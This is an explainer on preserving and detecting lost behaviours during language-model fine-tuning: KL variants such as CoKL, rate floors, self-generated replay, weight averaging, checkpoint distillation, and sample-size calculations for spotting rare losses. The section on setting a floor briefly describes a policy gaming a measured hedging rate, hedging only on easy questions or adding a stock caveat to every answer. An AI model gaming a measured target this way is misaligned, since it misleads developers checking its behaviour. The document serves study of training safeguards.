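These accounts cover developers who publish their methods, and the reasons they give concern speed, stability and scores on the trained tasks. None of these reasons shows that a model trained without the penalty keeps the properties the penalty was meant to preserve. On-policy training keeps a model fairly close to its starting point even without the penalty, but the evidence comes mostly from short runs on single tasks.

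### Low-rank adapters

Many smaller projects train a low-rank adapter instead of the whole network. The original weights stay frozen, and each weight matrix gets a trainable correction, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 adapter has about 262,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Such a restriction might partly substitute for the penalty. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer reported in 2023 that removing the KL penalty did not harm the performance of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with adapters on human-preference rewards. But an adapter restricts only the directions in which the weights can move, not how far, and a large change in a few directions can still alter the model's behaviour on every prompt.

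Later work has not settled whether adapters can replace the penalty. *Target Policy Optimization* used both rank-32 adapters and a KL coefficient of 0.001 in its experiments on grade-school mathematics, so those experiments don't separate the two effects. A proper test would train with and without each, and measure what the model kept as well as how much it learned.

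## How can a wanted property be protected, and its loss noticed?

An ordinary KL penalty resists every change to the model's responses, including those training is meant to make. Developers can instead choose a property to protect and let everything else change.

### Protecting only the correct answers

In the earlier example, a reference model answered a problem correctly 1% of the time, and the best policy at β = 0.1 was correct 99.6% of the time. At β = 1, the best policy is correct only 2.7% of the time, because the reverse KL penalty also protects the wrong answers. A low β allows a larger gain in accuracy, but it also weakens the protection of everything a developer might want to keep. With a forward KL penalty, the best policy is correct 90% of the time at β = 0.1 and 10% at β = 1.

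*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes a narrower penalty, correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL). It discards the wrong answers of both models and takes the forward KL divergence between what remains:

probability of a correct answer − β × KL(reference‖policy, among correct answers)

CoKL lets the policy shift any amount of probability from wrong answers to correct ones without a penalty, as long as it keeps the reference model's proportions among the correct ones. At the optimum every answer is correct whatever the value of the coefficient β, so β can be large without lowering the best achievable accuracy. An ordinary KL penalty with a tiny β has almost the same optimum, but it does little to limit the drift that real training causes.

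Each update makes stored correct answers from the reference model more likely and the policy's own correct answers less likely. Suppose 80% of the reference model's correct answers use algebra and 20% use a diagram, while the policy's split is 95% to 5%. Algebra then gets a net weight of 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15 in the update, and diagrams get +0.15. If the two splits already match, the two effects cancel.

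The main experiment trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat. During the chat stage, all the penalties applied only to a few hundred stored mathematics prompts, so they measured drift on the old task directly. The table gives average accuracy in mathematics and a reward model's score for chat, which can be negative.

| Chat training | Maths, 0.6B | Chat, 0.6B | Maths, 1.7B | Chat, 1.7B | Maths, 4B | Chat, 4B |
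|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet started | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| No penalty | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Reverse KL, all answers | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Forward KL, all answers | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| Imitating stored correct answers | 36.8 | 69.3 | 52.2 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 51.1 |
| CoKL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

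CoKL preserved about as much mathematical ability as imitating the reference model's stored correct answers. It was better for learning to chat, but the advantage was large only for the smallest model. Reverse KL did worse than no penalty on the 4-billion-parameter model, but the coefficients were tuned only on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so a different value might have avoided this.

The protection was also narrow, which the averages don't show. On questions from the same collection as the stored prompts, the largest model scored 60.3% before chat training, 57.4% after training with CoKL and 43.1% after training without a penalty. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, the corresponding scores were 57.6%, 41.0% and 39.0%.

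CoKL also needs a verifier, a program that tells correct answers from wrong ones. CoKL drops any prompt on which the reference model gets none of eight attempts right. A problem the model solves 1% of the time therefore has only an 8% chance of being included, so the rarest skills get the least protection. An honest "I don't know" usually counts as a wrong answer, and CoKL does not penalize the policy for losing that response. For properties without a verifier, the paper suggests a threshold on a continuous score, which would reintroduce the errors of whatever produces that score.

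### Setting a floor

CoKL fixes the proportions among correct answers but not how many answers are correct. In constrained training, a developer instead sets a minimum for the measured rate of responses with the wanted property, and maximises the reward subject to that minimum. A common method adds a bonus to the reward of every response that has the property. The bonus grows while the measured rate is below the minimum and shrinks towards zero while it is above.

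In the hedging example, the target at β = 0.1 hedges 17% of the time, down from 60%. A floor of 50% requires a bonus of about 0.16 for each hedged answer, which offsets most of the 0.2 advantage the reward model gives confident ones. The developer doesn't have to calculate the bonus in advance, because it keeps growing until the rate reaches the floor. If the reward model's preference were twice as strong, the bonus would settle at 0.36.

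A policy can meet a minimum average rate of hedging without hedging on the prompts that matter. It could meet the 50% requirement by hedging on easy questions and sounding certain on hard ones. It could also add "I may be wrong" to every answer, if the program that detects hedging counts that phrase.

The experiments with CoKL included a mild version of a floor. Whenever the policy answered fewer mathematics problems correctly than the reference model, an extra term made correct answers more likely, with a weight equal to the shortfall. Retention didn't improve consistently. On a scale where 0 is the result of training without a penalty and 100 is the model before chat training, it went from 72.4 to 71.7 for the smallest model, from 75.1 to 75.8 for the middle one and from 45.8 to 43.0 for the largest. Chat scores fell for all three. But this was a weak test of constrained training, because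 a shortfall of five percentage points gave the term a weight of only 0.05, and the weight didn't grow if the shortfall persisted.

### Replaying the starting model's own text

InstructGPT's pretraining term reduced forgetting, but most developers who fine-tune a model don't have its pretraining data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, instead sample documents from a frozen copy of the starting model. They then fine-tune with an added forward KL penalty on those documents, which keeps the model's next-token predictions on them close to the starting model's.

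An instruction-tuned model can still produce such documents. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, given only the marker that opens a text, wrote the beginnings of a medical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. Marek and colleagues then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge, but the penalty on self-generated text prevented almost all of this loss.

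Text from another model's pretraining data worked equally well with the KL penalty. But when the model was trained to predict that text in the ordinary way, it forgot more than it did with no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that ordinary prediction forces the model to learn a new kind of text, while the KL penalty only trains it to keep its existing predictions. They also found that a low-rank adapter on a smaller model learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning, which is evidence against relying on adapters to preserve a model's abilities.

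Replay fails when the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained one small model on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish. The model trained on less text improved its Spanish without losing English. The other could improve only by getting worse at English, and changing the strength of the penalty only shifted the balance between the two languages. Developers often train small models far past 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run, so this limit could matter in practice. Most of the experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer, and none used reinforcement learning.

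Self-generated text also covers only what the model tends to write unprompted. Few ordinary documents contain a chatbot refusing a request, so replaying such text would probably do little to preserve refusals. A developer could add the starting model's responses to harmful prompts, but would first have to think of protecting refusals.

### Averaging old and new weights

Another method needs no extra training. After fine-tuning, the developer mixes the two sets of weights:

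mixed weights = α × trained weights + (1 − α) × starting weights

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They trained OpenLLaMA, a 3-billion-parameter model, on the highest-scoring of several sampled responses. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined. They compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, low-rank adapters and distillation. Every method reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward, and averaging offered a better trade-off than nearly all the others.

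It also beat replay of real pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when the replayed text was four times the size of the preference-training data. Lin and colleagues think replay did poorly because that text was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. But a small sample was enough for Marek and colleagues, so low coverage of the pretraining data may not be the whole explanation. The two teams' different training methods and model sizes could also account for the difference in results.

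Averaging only the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and the older skills. Lin and colleagues therefore divided the network into three blocks and searched for the α for each block that gave the highest reward, keeping the average α fixed. With an average of 0.2, this raised the win rate of Zephyr 7B, a DPO-trained model, from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9, and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The gains are small, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some forgetting remains.

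Averaging can't target a particular property, and its effect on any one behaviour is hard to predict. Suppose training cuts refusals from 99% to 50%. If the log-odds of refusing changed linearly with the weights, a model with an equal mix of the old and new weights would refuse 91% of the time. Real networks may not behave this way, so developers have to test each mixture, and they will choose α based on the properties they test.

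### Using an earlier checkpoint as a teacher

Developers can also try to restore a behaviour after training has removed it. In on-policy distillation, the current model (the student) generates responses, and a frozen teacher model computes its own probabilities for each next token. Training lowers the reverse KL divergence from the student to the teacher. When the teacher is an earlier checkpoint, this amounts to keeping the KL penalty and dropping the reward. *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) applies this method to models that have forgotten skills through SFT. The teacher is the checkpoint from before the new task, so the method needs no stronger outside model.

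Yiran's notes on Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* list results for Qwen3 8B, which the company trained to answer questions about internal documents.

| Model | Internal questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on a mixture with 70% documents | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

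Distillation recovered four of the six points that the mixture had cost in following instructions, and the model kept its new knowledge.

Checkpoints saved during a single reinforcement learning run can serve as many teachers. In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool and saved 100 checkpoints. The last checkpoint solved 2,808 validation questions, but 4,553 were each solved by at least three checkpoints. Bian and colleagues treat the difference as forgotten ability, though some of it is probably luck. If each checkpoint independently had a 3% chance of solving a question, there would be a 58% chance that at least three of the 100 solved it.

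The method starts with the best checkpoint as the student and repeatedly picks as teacher the checkpoint that solves the most questions the student currently misses. It distils only on the student's failed attempts at problems where the teacher succeeds more often. Average accuracy on seven question-answering tests rose from 35.6% to 38.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model, from 47.8% to 50.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 38.8% to 46.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The smallest model still got worse on one of the seven tests, falling from 35.8% to 34.3%. A question-by-question check of the 4-billion-parameter model found that the student regained the ability to answer 60 of 2,000 validation questions but lost it on some others.

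A teacher model can restore only the properties it still had when the developer saved it. The student also has to generate text on which the teacher's feedback is useful. Bian and colleagues compare the two models only on the student's most likely next tokens, so training doesn't directly encourage an opening that the student has almost stopped using.

### Measuring divergence away from the training prompts

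To notice a loss, a developer can keep a fixed set of prompts out of training, sort them into groups such as translation, medical questions and harmful requests, and measure the KL divergence for each group. This needs no verifier or labels, so the developer can use it to find groups that changed unexpectedly, but not to tell whether the change was harmful.

Even a group's average can miss the loss of a rare behaviour. Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses contain a warning, and the policy now gives one only once in a million responses. This adds 0.01 nats to the reverse KL and 0.08 to the forward KL. But each response with a warning has become about 10,000 times less likely, a change of 9.2 nats. A developer can look for such losses by scoring saved responses from the reference model under the new model and reading the ones whose probability fell most. Changes in log-probability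 vary more for long responses, so it is best to compare responses of similar length.

### Testing the property itself

Only a direct test of each behaviour before and after training, with separate results, shows whether that behaviour has declined. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on long mathematical solutions, using SFT with a KL penalty. Average accuracy in mathematics rose from 20.1% to 34.5%, while the average of seven other tests fell by only 3.4 points, from 52.7 to 49.3. But the score on one of the seven, which tests whether the model follows precise instructions, fell from 78.1% to 34.2%. That drop alone would have lowered the average by 6.3 points, but gains on other tests offset nearly half of it.

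Zhu and colleagues propose an alternative to ordinary SFT that stops raising a token's probability once it is 28% higher than under a recent copy of the model. A model trained this way scored 69.8% on instruction following, with similar gains in mathematics. When the same method followed a warm-up phase of ordinary SFT, the final score was 33.1%, so checking only the second phase could have missed when the damage occurred.

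The choice of tests limits which losses a developer can find. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, checks its final models for forgetting with tests of format instructions, everyday requests and broad knowledge. None of these tests is designed to detect a loss of calibration or refusals.

Rare behaviours also need large samples. If a behaviour has frequency p before training and q afterwards, the number of responses needed from each model is roughly

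7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². It gives a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the change when it is real (the power).

| Before | After | Responses per model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 1,600 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

With 500 responses per model, a fall from 1% to 0.5% would mean about five cases before training and two or three after, a difference that chance often produces. Complete disappearance is easier to detect, because if a behaviour still occurred 1% of the time, 300 responses would have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

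Testing many properties requires even more responses. With 50 properties and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a developer should expect two or three false alarms even if nothing has changed. Lowering the rate to 0.1% for each property reduces the expected number of false alarms to 0.05, but detecting the fall from 1% to 0.5% then takes about 10,200 responses per model.

The formula also assumes that responses are independent. If some prompts produce the behaviour far more often than others, 100 responses to each of 47 prompts provide much less information than one response to each of 4,700 prompts. Giving both models the same prompts removes some of this variation from the comparison. It also lets the developer compare results prompt by prompt and find losses that gains on other prompts would cancel in the total.

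### Properties that nobody listed

CoKL protects answers that a verifier accepts, a floor protects a measured rate, and replay protects what appears in the sampled text. MARA gives equal probability to all answers above a reward threshold, so it also depends on the score. Averaging and distillation can restore a property that nobody named, but they can also restore unwanted behaviour, and developers choose the mixture or checkpoint using the tests they already have. The cautious imitator would need no list of properties, but Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to build it.

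People can look for losses they didn't think to test for by reading ordinary responses from the old and new models side by side, without knowing which model wrote which. If a change affects one response in 100, someone who reads 300 pairs has a 95% chance of reading at least one affected pair. The reader still has to notice the change, and a missing caveat is harder to notice than an added error.
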